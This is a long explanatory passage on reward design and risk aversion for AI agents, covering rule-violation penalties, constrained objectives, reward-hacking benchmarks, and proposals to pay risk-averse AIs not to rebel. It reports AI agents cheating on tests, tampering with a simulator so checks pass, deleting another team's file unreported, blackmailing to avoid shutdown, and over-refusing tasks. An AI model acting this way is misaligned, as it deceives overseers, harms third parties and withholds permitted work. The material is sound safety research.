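The most direct way to fix an outcome-only reward is to keep it and add a penalty for particular harmful steps. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent that makes phone calls for customers. The agent might settle a billing dispute sooner by calling outside business hours or skipping the bank's identity checks, and a reward for settling disputes favours both shortcuts. Li and Shi focus on detecting harmful steps because a program can rarely tell whether a half-finished call is going well, but can easily detect that the agent called at 3 am.

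One method checks every action against a fixed set of rules. When an action breaks a rule, training penalises only that action, not the whole attempt. The agent earns a small credit when it does what a rule requires, such as checking a precondition before it acts. The algorithm compares outcomes across a group of attempts, compares steps separately, and then combines the two results, so that a large outcome reward cannot make a small penalty negligible.

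This also lets an agent learn from tasks it cannot yet do. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail, and two of them run a destructive command. An outcome-only reward gives all four a zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If an attempt loses a point for running the destructive command, the average step score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The careful attempts then get a value of +1 and the destructive ones −1, so training makes the command less likely.

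Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, five times with each reward.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

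The difference in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between training runs. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05, so the agent did not avoid violations by doing less. But it failed roughly nine tasks in ten with either reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about a capable agent that could finish more tasks by breaking rules. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, where success was high, agents trained on the outcome alone broke a rule in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the full method almost never did. In those tasks, breaking a rule did not determine whether the agent succeeded. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* covers the harder case, where violations increase the reward, and finds that a penalty worked less well once the habit of breaking rules had formed.

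A penalty can fail badly if the agent learns from nothing else. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, and when Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run. Penalising a lack of progress risks the same result, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to do nothing. The full method also needed the credit for compliant actions and a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour. Without them, only some training runs produced agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

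The penalty covers only written rules that a program can check, and Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand. A language model acting as judge could cover more kinds of harm, but Li and Shi warn that the agent may then learn to fool the judge.

### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

A penalty puts a price on harm, and a designer who misjudges the price gets the wrong behaviour. An alternative is to state how much harm is acceptable and let training find the price. This is called a constrained objective:

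maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected return on the task, J_C is its expected harm, such as crashes per trip, and d is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size, λ, changes during training. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm trains the agent to increase L, and after each round it adjusts the multiplier:

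new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured harm − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty for harm rises when the agent does more harm than the limit allows and falls when it does less. It never falls below zero, because a negative penalty would reward harm.

Suppose the delivery vehicle can travel at three speeds, and the designer accepts crashes on at most 1% of trips.

| Speed | Reward per trip | Chance of a crash |
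|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3% |
| Medium | 8 | 1% |
| Slow | 5 | 0.1% |

With λ at zero, the vehicle drives fast and its crash rate exceeds the limit by 2 percentage points. If η is 2,000, each round adds 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 to λ, the penalty for a crash. After three rounds λ is 120. Driving fast is then worth 10 − 0.03 × 120 = 6.4, medium speed is worth 6.8 and slow is worth about 4.9, so the vehicle changes to medium speed. Its crash rate now equals the limit, so λ stays at 120.

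An adjustable multiplier works better than a fixed penalty when conditions change. If winter doubles all three crash rates, a vehicle with a fixed penalty of 120 still drives at medium speed and crashes on 2% of its trips. If training continues with an adjustable multiplier, λ rises past 167, above which driving slowly is the better choice.

The winter example also shows a weakness: a policy can meet the limit on average over training while the saved copy exceeds it. At the slow speed the vehicle crashes on only 0.2% of trips, which is below the limit, so λ falls until the vehicle speeds up again. The policy keeps switching between the two speeds. Its crash rate averages about 1% over many rounds, but the copy that the developer saves at the end may crash on 2% of trips. The developer therefore has to test the saved copy.

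The adjustment is less reliable when harms are rare. If the limit is one crash in 100,000 trips and each round contains 1,000 trips, a vehicle exactly at the limit will have no crashes in about 99 of every 100 rounds. The multiplier drifts down during those rounds, then jumps after a crash. Undetected harm counts as zero, so it never raises the multiplier. The limit also applies to the average, so a steady 1% risk on each of 100 trips counts the same as 99 safe trips followed by one certain crash. One response is to use a risk-averse objective, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

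A limit on harm also doesn't fix a task reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. Under a strict limit on collisions, the CoastRunners boat could have crashed less and still kept circling its lagoon.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

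Bonuses for progress can become more attractive than finishing, as they did in CoastRunners. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not charge it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which is higher when the agent is closer to its goal. Each step then earns a bonus of

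F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor. When the bonuses are discounted and added up over an attempt of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(starting situation)

If the final situation has a potential of zero, the bonus totals −Φ(starting situation), whatever the agent did on the way. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in at least one task.

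Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that stayed in an intermediate stage forever because it earned a bonus of 6 for each step there. Giving that stage a potential of 6 instead would have helped. Ignoring discounting, the agent would gain 6 when it entered the stage, gain nothing extra while it stayed and lose 6 when it left. It would lose a point for each step it stayed, as it did before the designer added any guidance, and would still earn 99 for a full cycle.

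Designers can easily mishandle the potential at the end of an attempt. Suppose a car earns 100 points for arriving, and its potential rises from 0 to 100 along the route. If it crashes halfway and keeps the 50 points it has gained, crashing scores higher than staying parked. The designer has to set the potential to zero at the crash, which takes the 50 points back.

This kind of guidance helps an agent find the best policy, but it cannot fix a reward whose best policy is dangerous. In Jueng's grid, a potential that rises towards the goal might have helped the agents trained with a pit reward of +5, which never learned that the goal was worth more. With a pit reward of +20, the pit would still be the better destination whatever potential was used.

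The proof also does not guarantee that the guidance will speed up learning. Li and Shi gave a model credit whenever a mathematical proof had fewer steps left to establish. The model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. On software repair, early attempts passed none of the hidden tests, so they all earned the same credit and the guidance had no effect. Li and Shi's algorithm rescales this credit separately from the outcome reward, so the 1999 proof does not strictly apply to it.

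### Treating the written reward as evidence

The repairs so far assume that the designer knows which harms to penalise or limit. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about harms that the designer never thought of. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later comes to lava. The reward does not cover lava, so a robot that takes it literally gives lava a weight of zero and walks through it.

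Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments the designer had in mind. The probability that someone who wants r would write r̃ is then

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the behaviour that r̃ produces in those environments scores according to r, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible r. Since the designer's environments contained no lava, a reward under which lava is harmless and one under which it is disastrous explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot therefore knows that it does not know, and can plan cautiously.

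Suppose a delivery vehicle trained on dry roads reaches a flooded crossing. Driving through earns 10, while a detour earns 8. The written reward includes no penalty for water, so a vehicle that follows it literally will drive through. If the vehicle instead assigns equal probability to the designer scoring the water at 0, −5 or −100, the average is −35. Driving through is then worth −25, well below the detour's 8.

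This depends on the vehicle recognising that the water is something new. If its cameras classify the flood as wet road, it will follow its reward as written. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the vehicle has to work out what each of the many rewards the designer might have written would have led to. And it assumes that the written reward worked in the environment it was written for. The CoastRunners reward failed in the game the researchers used it for, so an agent that trusted it there would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what they wanted.

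Singha's method, uncertainty-aware reward discounting, is a recent attempt to make agents cautious about doubtful rewards without this calculation. It treats two kinds of disagreement as signs that a reward may be unreliable. The first is between several networks that the agent trains to predict the value of each action, which tend to disagree about actions it has rarely tried. The second is between the scores that several annotators give to the same action. The more disagreement there is, the less the reward counts. Suppose the agent expects 10 from an unfamiliar action and 6 from a familiar one. If the method keeps 40% of the first value and 90% of the second, the values become 4 and 5.4, so the agent chooses the familiar action. Designers have to be careful with penalties, because reducing an uncertain −10 to −4 in the same way would make a possible danger look smaller.

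Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds, and violations stayed close to zero when the annotators' scores contained 10–30% random noise. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the networks or annotators disagree. Singha mentions a cleaning robot that hides rubbish because it is rewarded for visible cleanliness. If every annotator sees a tidy room and gives it full marks, the agent gets no warning because nobody disagrees. The same problem applies to the OpenAI agent that copied a hidden software library, because a grader comparing its work with the original would have found a perfect match.

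### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its training in response to the Hugging Face incident. The main change to RL is wider use of alignment reward models, which are trained to score an agent's behaviour for safety. Like Li and Shi's penalties, they are meant to discourage unsafe behaviour across many kinds of task, but their scoring is learned instead of based on fixed rules. They can therefore detect harms that nobody listed in advance, but agents may learn to score well without behaving safely.

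OpenAI is also training models to be more honest about what they have done and to resist messages that other agents send through unofficial channels. It will set severity thresholds at which staff must contain a problem, correct it during training or fix it before the next run. It will also run alignment tests on models that teach other models, since students can pick up their teachers' habits. The announcement includes neither experimental results for these changes nor the size of any penalty.

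Some results arrived in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits improvements from the choice of pre-training data to grading during RL, so the comparison cannot show how much the new rewards contributed. Many of the methods were also in development before July. The system card adds that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can reveal about its behaviour in new situations.

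In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra tried to attack outside targets more often than Sol did, although it may not have believed that anyone could be hurt. A developer could not have predicted this from ordinary coding work, where flags halved.

### Recent cheating rates

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The finding comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

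| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table mainly compares companies, but it also includes some older models. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, lies entirely below the Opus 5 figure. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models is larger still. Low rates are achievable, but Gray Swan does not investigate why the rates differ, and none of these companies has published a comparison in which only the reward changed.

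Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan scored Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equally, but the blogger peralice measured average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). In July, the UK's AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

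### Checking that a repair worked

The easiest check is to repeat the test that exposed the problem, but a model can learn to pass that test without changing much else. Anthropic saw this with a test in which earlier Claude models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of older models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a task that looked quite different from the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing.

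A developer therefore needs to test the repair in situations that were not used to design it. If the fault was an agent opening a forbidden database, the new tests might involve forbidden email accounts, spending limits or another team's files. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. For experiments that need fewer resources, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid-world safety problems into text that language models can work on. The original grid worlds pair the reward the agent sees with a hidden score for what the designer wanted, so a repair that raises only the visible reward is easy to spot.

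The tests also have to look for more than one kind of misbehaviour, because a repair may replace one kind with another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried to stop 22 models from cheating on 23 hacking tasks by changing their instructions, not their rewards. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure. Someone who counted only web searches would have thought the instructions worked better than they did. Testers also need to inspect what models did, not just ask them, because most models in AISI's July test would not admit to cheating.

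A repaired model may also behave well only when it recognises a test. peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and added a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from a single task, but the method takes little effort and any developer can use it. If a model cheats less when told that it is being tested, its scores on other tests it can recognise probably overstate how well the repair worked.

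Finally, a developer has to check that the agent still does its job. A model can avoid all violations by refusing every task, much as the logic-puzzle model stopped answering when wrong answers lost 20 points. A developer can detect this by giving the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in what it is allowed to do. Suppose there are 50 pairs, and the agent has permission to open a database in only one task of each pair. Before the repair, it finishes 45 of the permitted tasks and opens the database without permission in 30 of the others. One new penalty reduces these figures to 43 and 3, while a heavier one reduces them to 15 and 0. The heavier penalty is better if the developer counts only violations, but it leaves most of the permitted tasks unfinished.

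## How cautious an agent should be, and who decides

Every fix in the previous section requires somebody to choose a number, such as the size of a penalty or a limit on harm. Most of the fixes also leave the agent risk-neutral. A developer can instead make the agent risk-averse by changing the objective it maximises.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, and the designer chooses what share of outcomes to count. At a level of 10%, the agent tries to raise the average of the worst tenth of its possible returns and ignores the rest. At 100%, it is risk-neutral.

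The delivery vehicle scores 10 for arriving, −20 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. On a morning when it has an 80% chance of arriving, setting out scores +4 on average, so a risk-neutral vehicle sets out. Of 100 such trips, 20 end in a crash. At a level of 10%, only the worst ten trips count, and they all score −20. At 50%, the worst 50 count, and these 20 crashes and 30 arrivals average −2. The vehicle stays parked in both cases, and it sets out only if the level is above 60%.

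For this reward, CVaR multiplies the risk tolerance by the chosen level. The risk-neutral vehicle accepts a crash risk of up to one in three, so a vehicle using CVaR at a level of 10% accepts up to one in 30. Scoring a crash at −10,000 gave a tolerance of about one in a thousand, and matching that with CVaR would take a level of 0.3%. The vehicle would then learn from only the worst three trips in every thousand, so making it this cautious would take a great deal of data.

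CVaR also does nothing about a harm that the reward leaves out, because such a harm never lowers the return.

Researchers have applied the idea to language models, where the bad outcomes are rare harmful answers. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained this way earned a higher average reward than the alternatives on the prompts that drew the worst answers. That method fixes the level of caution during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one model that takes the level of caution as an input, so an operator can adjust it without retraining the model.

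### Constant absolute risk aversion

Another approach keeps every outcome but gives large gains less and less weight. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), an agent values an amount x at

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

and maximises the average of u. The larger the number a, the more cautious the agent.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through a coin flip for $100 with a = 0.01. The average of exp(−0.01x) is 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684. A guaranteed amount c is equally good if exp(−0.01c) is also 0.684, which gives

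c = −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38

The agent would therefore choose a guaranteed $39 over the coin flip, but would choose the coin flip over a guaranteed $37. Repeating the calculation for other prizes shows how quickly the size of the prize stops affecting the agent's choices.

| Prize on a coin flip | Average | Worth to the agent (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 |
| $100 | $50 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 |
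| $1 million | $500,000 | $69 |

With small prizes the agent is nearly risk-neutral. With large ones, only the probability matters.

A CARA agent's risk aversion is "constant" in that it doesn't change with wealth. If the agent already has w dollars, every outcome's value is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−aw), so the agent ranks its options the same way whether it is rich or poor.

### What ordinary rewards cannot express

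The expected return of an ordinary reward, r(s, a), cannot express most risk-sensitive aims, as Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023).

For example, suppose a delivery company wants high profits but would be ruined by losing more than 15 in a day. Its vehicle either earns or loses 10 on its morning run. In the afternoon, it can park and earn nothing, or take a job that earns 5 nine times in ten and loses 8 otherwise. The vehicle should take the job after a good morning but park after a bad one, when losing another 8 would bring the day's loss to 18 and ruin the company. But the depot, the road and the job are the same on both afternoons, so an ordinary reward gives "take the job" the same score each time and can't favour the job on one afternoon and parking on the other.

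A CARA agent would not have this problem, because its choices do not depend on what it has already earned. But a designer can't make an agent CARA by applying the curve to each step's reward. Suppose a trading program holds two positions, and one always gains 100 when the other loses 100, so the total never changes and there is no risk. Applying the curve to each result separately, with a = 0.01, gives −exp(−1) − exp(1), or about −3.1. Two results of zero would give −2, so the program would lose reward for holding a perfect hedge.

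A designer who wants a risk-averse agent therefore has to change more than the reward's numbers. One remedy is to include the running total in the information the agent sees, and to pay a single reward at the end, based on the final total. CVaR needs a further step, because the agent does not know in advance which outcomes will count as the worst. For a level α, it can be written as

CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b − (average shortfall below b) / α

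For any fixed threshold b, this is an average again, so the designer can train with several thresholds and keep the best. The designer can instead use a training algorithm built for risk-sensitive aims. In that case, an investigator also has to examine the algorithm, because the reward function's indifference point no longer describes what the agent was trained to accept.

### Paying a risk-averse agent to cooperate

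The most ambitious use of CARA concerns agents that end up with aims their developers never intended. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill point out that such an agent has little to lose by rebelling, because its developer would retrain it or shut it down if it openly pursued its own aims. They propose paying the agent and letting it spend the money largely as it likes, so that it has something to lose.

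Paying a risk-neutral agent to cooperate would be far too expensive. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources, it will cooperate only if offered more than half of them. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want companies to train agents to be risk-averse about the money and computing power that the agents themselves control.

Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and q the chance that the developer keeps its promise to pay. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, cooperating is better when the payment x satisfies

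x > −(1/a) × ln(1 − p/q)

The table uses a = 0.01 and rounds up to whole dollars.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99% | 95% | no payment is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill use the $394 case as their main example. The sum is the present value of all future payments, or about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. They recommend paying far more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AI systems may have interests that matter morally.

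A wide range of values for a would work. With a = 0.000001, the agent is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, and the payment rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable agent. But an agent that is too cautious may prefer stealing a small sum to cooperating for a larger but less certain one. Suppose the agent can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At a = 0.01 it cooperates, but if a is above about 0.07 it steals.

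Risk aversion about its own pay need not make an agent timid in its work. If a task's return G lies between 0 and 1, a developer could pay

x = −100 × ln(1 − 0.9G)

which is $230 for full marks and $60 for half marks. To an agent with a = 0.01, a coin flip between full marks and zero is then exactly as good as half marks for certain, so it maximises the average return. Thornley and MacAskill compare this to the bonuses that make cautious traders take more risk with a hedge fund's money. It also means that the proposal does not make a delivery vehicle drive more carefully. The vehicle could be very cautious about its wages while the reward for its driving still favoured a trip with a one-in-five chance of a crash.

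### Objections and replies

Paying an agent doesn't work if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this is true of extremely powerful agents, but reply that weaker ones will probably come first, and that developers could pay those agents to reveal their real aims or do safety research.

Even if small payments can steer a CARA agent, a criminal or another AI would find it hard to outbid the developer, because the agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and a 50% chance of being paid by an outsider, it turns the outsider down even if the offer is the whole universe. The agent would also suspect that the outsider's offer was a test. This defence works only while the agent trusts the developer more than the outsider, and an outsider who paid in advance would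 be harder to resist.

Some critics doubt that payment can buy good work on problems such as alignment research, where nobody can yet tell good work from bad. Thornley and MacAskill suggest promising payment for later, once people can judge the work. In their example, a five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633. For this to work, the agent has to believe that the company will still exist and pay.

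Other critics would rather have risk-neutral agents, because a failed attempt to seize power would do more than a quiet deal to convince the public of the danger. Defenders of cautious agents answer that an agent would try to seize power only if it had a real chance of success, and that paid agents could provide evidence without that risk. Critics also worry that a cautious agent with hidden aims might refuse deals too, since admitting to those aims is risky.

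A clever agent might also reason that it should be less cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 a bet (the paper misstates it as $250), and the chance of ending 100 bets with a loss is only about 7%. An agent that expects many similar choices might therefore start to act as if it were risk-neutral. This argument doesn't work on CARA agents, because an agent that rejects each of several independent bets also rejects the whole set. Thornley and MacAskill consider this stability an advantage, but it also means that the agent would turn down a package of bets that most people would be glad to have.

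The most serious difficulty that Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge concerns agents that care directly about human welfare. Such an agent might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, or do something drastic to prevent one. Paying the agent helps if it expects to be able to spend the money on reducing the damage. If it thinks the chance of being able to do so is s, it will tolerate an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is 50% and 10 when s is 90%. But some useful instructions might multiply a very small risk by 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare.

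The proposal might not have prevented the incidents of July 2026. Those agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they were seeking money or computing power for themselves. Thornley and MacAskill note that an agent can in principle be risk-averse about resources and still cheat on its tasks.

### Whether trained caution holds at high stakes

Developers can afford to train an agent only on small gambles, and they can't safely train it on a real chance to seize power. The proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones.

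In July 2026, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make risk-averse choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each question included a safe option with a better chance of a smaller prize.

| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
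|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in two other model families. A small amount of training produced a substantial change, but the best version still made the wrong choice about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. The gambles were also hypothetical, and Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that even people's hypothetical choices do not predict their real ones well.

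A model trained on menus of gambles may learn only how to answer menus. Dhoot and colleagues tried to avoid this in September with character training, which teaches a general disposition. They wrote short constitutions in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave one copy of a model a constitution and trained a second copy, without it, to respond to open-ended situations as the first would. The training included no menus with numerical probabilities.

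The results differed between model families, so a developer could not have predicted from one family how the method would work on the other. On the original menus, the two Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as copies that were shown the constitution, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the order reversed. The best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained on menus. For Gemma, training on menus worked at least as well as character training.

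The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model also became too cautious. It refused every time the correct answer was to accept a slightly favourable gamble. Training also increased all four models' preference for short-term rewards. This side effect complicates the proposal, because an agent that cares less about the future will want much more money to wait five years for its pay.

One of the test questions shows how extreme the target itself is. The model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles, either of which loses everything if it fails. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Their average gains are about $14,000 and $679,000. With a = 0.01, the correct answer is the first, because almost nothing matters except the chance of losing everything. Such caution may be good in an agent that might otherwise rebel, but few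 people would want it in a financial adviser.

### Deferring to the user

The adviser's client might reasonably expect to set the level of caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user, so it should take the risks the user would take. A tool exists to get good results, so experts can set its attitude to risk, much as they design investment funds.

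The case for deference is strongest when only the user is affected. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, two people prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one where they are sure of a table. Each puts the chance of getting into the fashionable one at 50% and would enjoy it more than twice as much. An agent that maximises average enjoyment would send them both there. But one of them would rather be sure of dinner, and there is no reason for a booking agent to overrule her. Her preference is also typical, since in experiments the paper cites, 56–81% of people were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral.

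Retirement savings are a harder test, because the user may not have one consistent attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce the broker Charles Schwab's comparison of three portfolios, each starting with $10,000 in 1970.

| Portfolio | Value in 2014 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

A saver who dislikes losing money in any year will choose a conservative portfolio. If the same saver also fears retiring with too little, that portfolio may be the riskiest choice. An agent investing for the saver cannot act on both fears, and if it learns from the saver's ratings after each bad month, it will act only on the fear of short-term losses.

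The agent also has to work out the user's attitude to risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that language models made reasonable choices for a described person in simple situations but did worse in more complex ones. Deferring to the user's attitude is therefore least reliable in complex decisions, where users are most likely to want help.

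### Limits set by developers

Developers can leave the user in full control, fix a single attitude to risk for everyone, or choose something in between, such as a default that users can partly adjust. If a financial agent deferred completely to a client who loves gambling, it might put all the client's savings into lottery tickets. A menu like Schwab's avoids this, because the client can choose an aggressive portfolio but no option consists entirely of shares. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who knowingly offers an unreasonable option may share responsibility for the loss.

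A developer who does not know what a user wants needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone who decides for another person should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if the seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver can repair them and arrive late without asking the passengers, but needs their permission to drive with the belts broken. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule accounts for losses but not missed gains. Under the rule, the 1970 saver would get the conservative portfolio and end up about $500,000 worse off than with the aggressive one, though the saver may never notice the loss.

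Buchak's rule is more convincing for severe and irreversible harms than for ordinary financial ups and downs. Over 44 years of saving, a good average return can make up for many bad years, but no gain can make up for a death that a seat belt would have prevented.

Some default levels of caution are unintended. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty also made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. The effect persisted under prompts meant to counteract it, so a user may not be able to make such a model bolder by asking.

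### People who never agreed to the risk

Neither the user nor the developer can accept a risk on behalf of a stranger. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is very averse to being late, and whose self-driving car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time.

Suppose being late scores −100 and being on time scores 0, and that speeding reduces the chance of being late from 30% to 5%. A risk-neutral car gains 25 points on average by speeding. A car that maximises CVaR at the 10% level, which is its average score over the worst 10% of outcomes, gains 50, because speeding raises that average from −100 to −50. Making the car more cautious about lateness therefore doubles its incentive to speed. An agent is always cautious about particular outcomes, so one that is cautious on its user's behalf can still be reckless towards everyone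 else.

The developer could include the danger to pedestrians in the objective, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, under which exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Ordinary driving can meet this standard because pedestrians accept a small danger from cars and in return get deliveries, ambulances and lifts. A car that speeds because its passenger overslept doesn't meet it, since the people it endangers get nothing in return. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked was in a similar position, with no part in the test and no say in how AISI ran it.

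Hansson's principle settles clear cases, but a regulator that wanted to limit crashes per kilometre would still have to choose the limit. The principle does rule out letting the passenger choose it alone. Where third parties could be harmed, an agent should therefore defer to its user only within limits that the user can't change. Developers can build in those limits, but they also profit from faster cars, which is a reason for public authorities to set the limits.

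### Harms nobody foresaw

All of this assumes that someone has thought of the harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) that no practical amount of forethought is enough for a sufficiently capable agent.

In one scenario from the literature, a coding agent runs a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reported score improves while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. Risk aversion would not prevent this, because tampering reliably raises the score and so looks like the safe choice. A designer could forbid both changes, but would have to anticipate them first.

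The argument applies under these conditions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment fully and finds the policy with the highest expected reward.
- How good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- An agent that maximised an unrelated reward would do far worse than one that acted without any knowledge. A robot with random controls falls over, while a supremely capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

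Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, which lies between those two levels of performance. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

I ≥ (1/p) × K, where K = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

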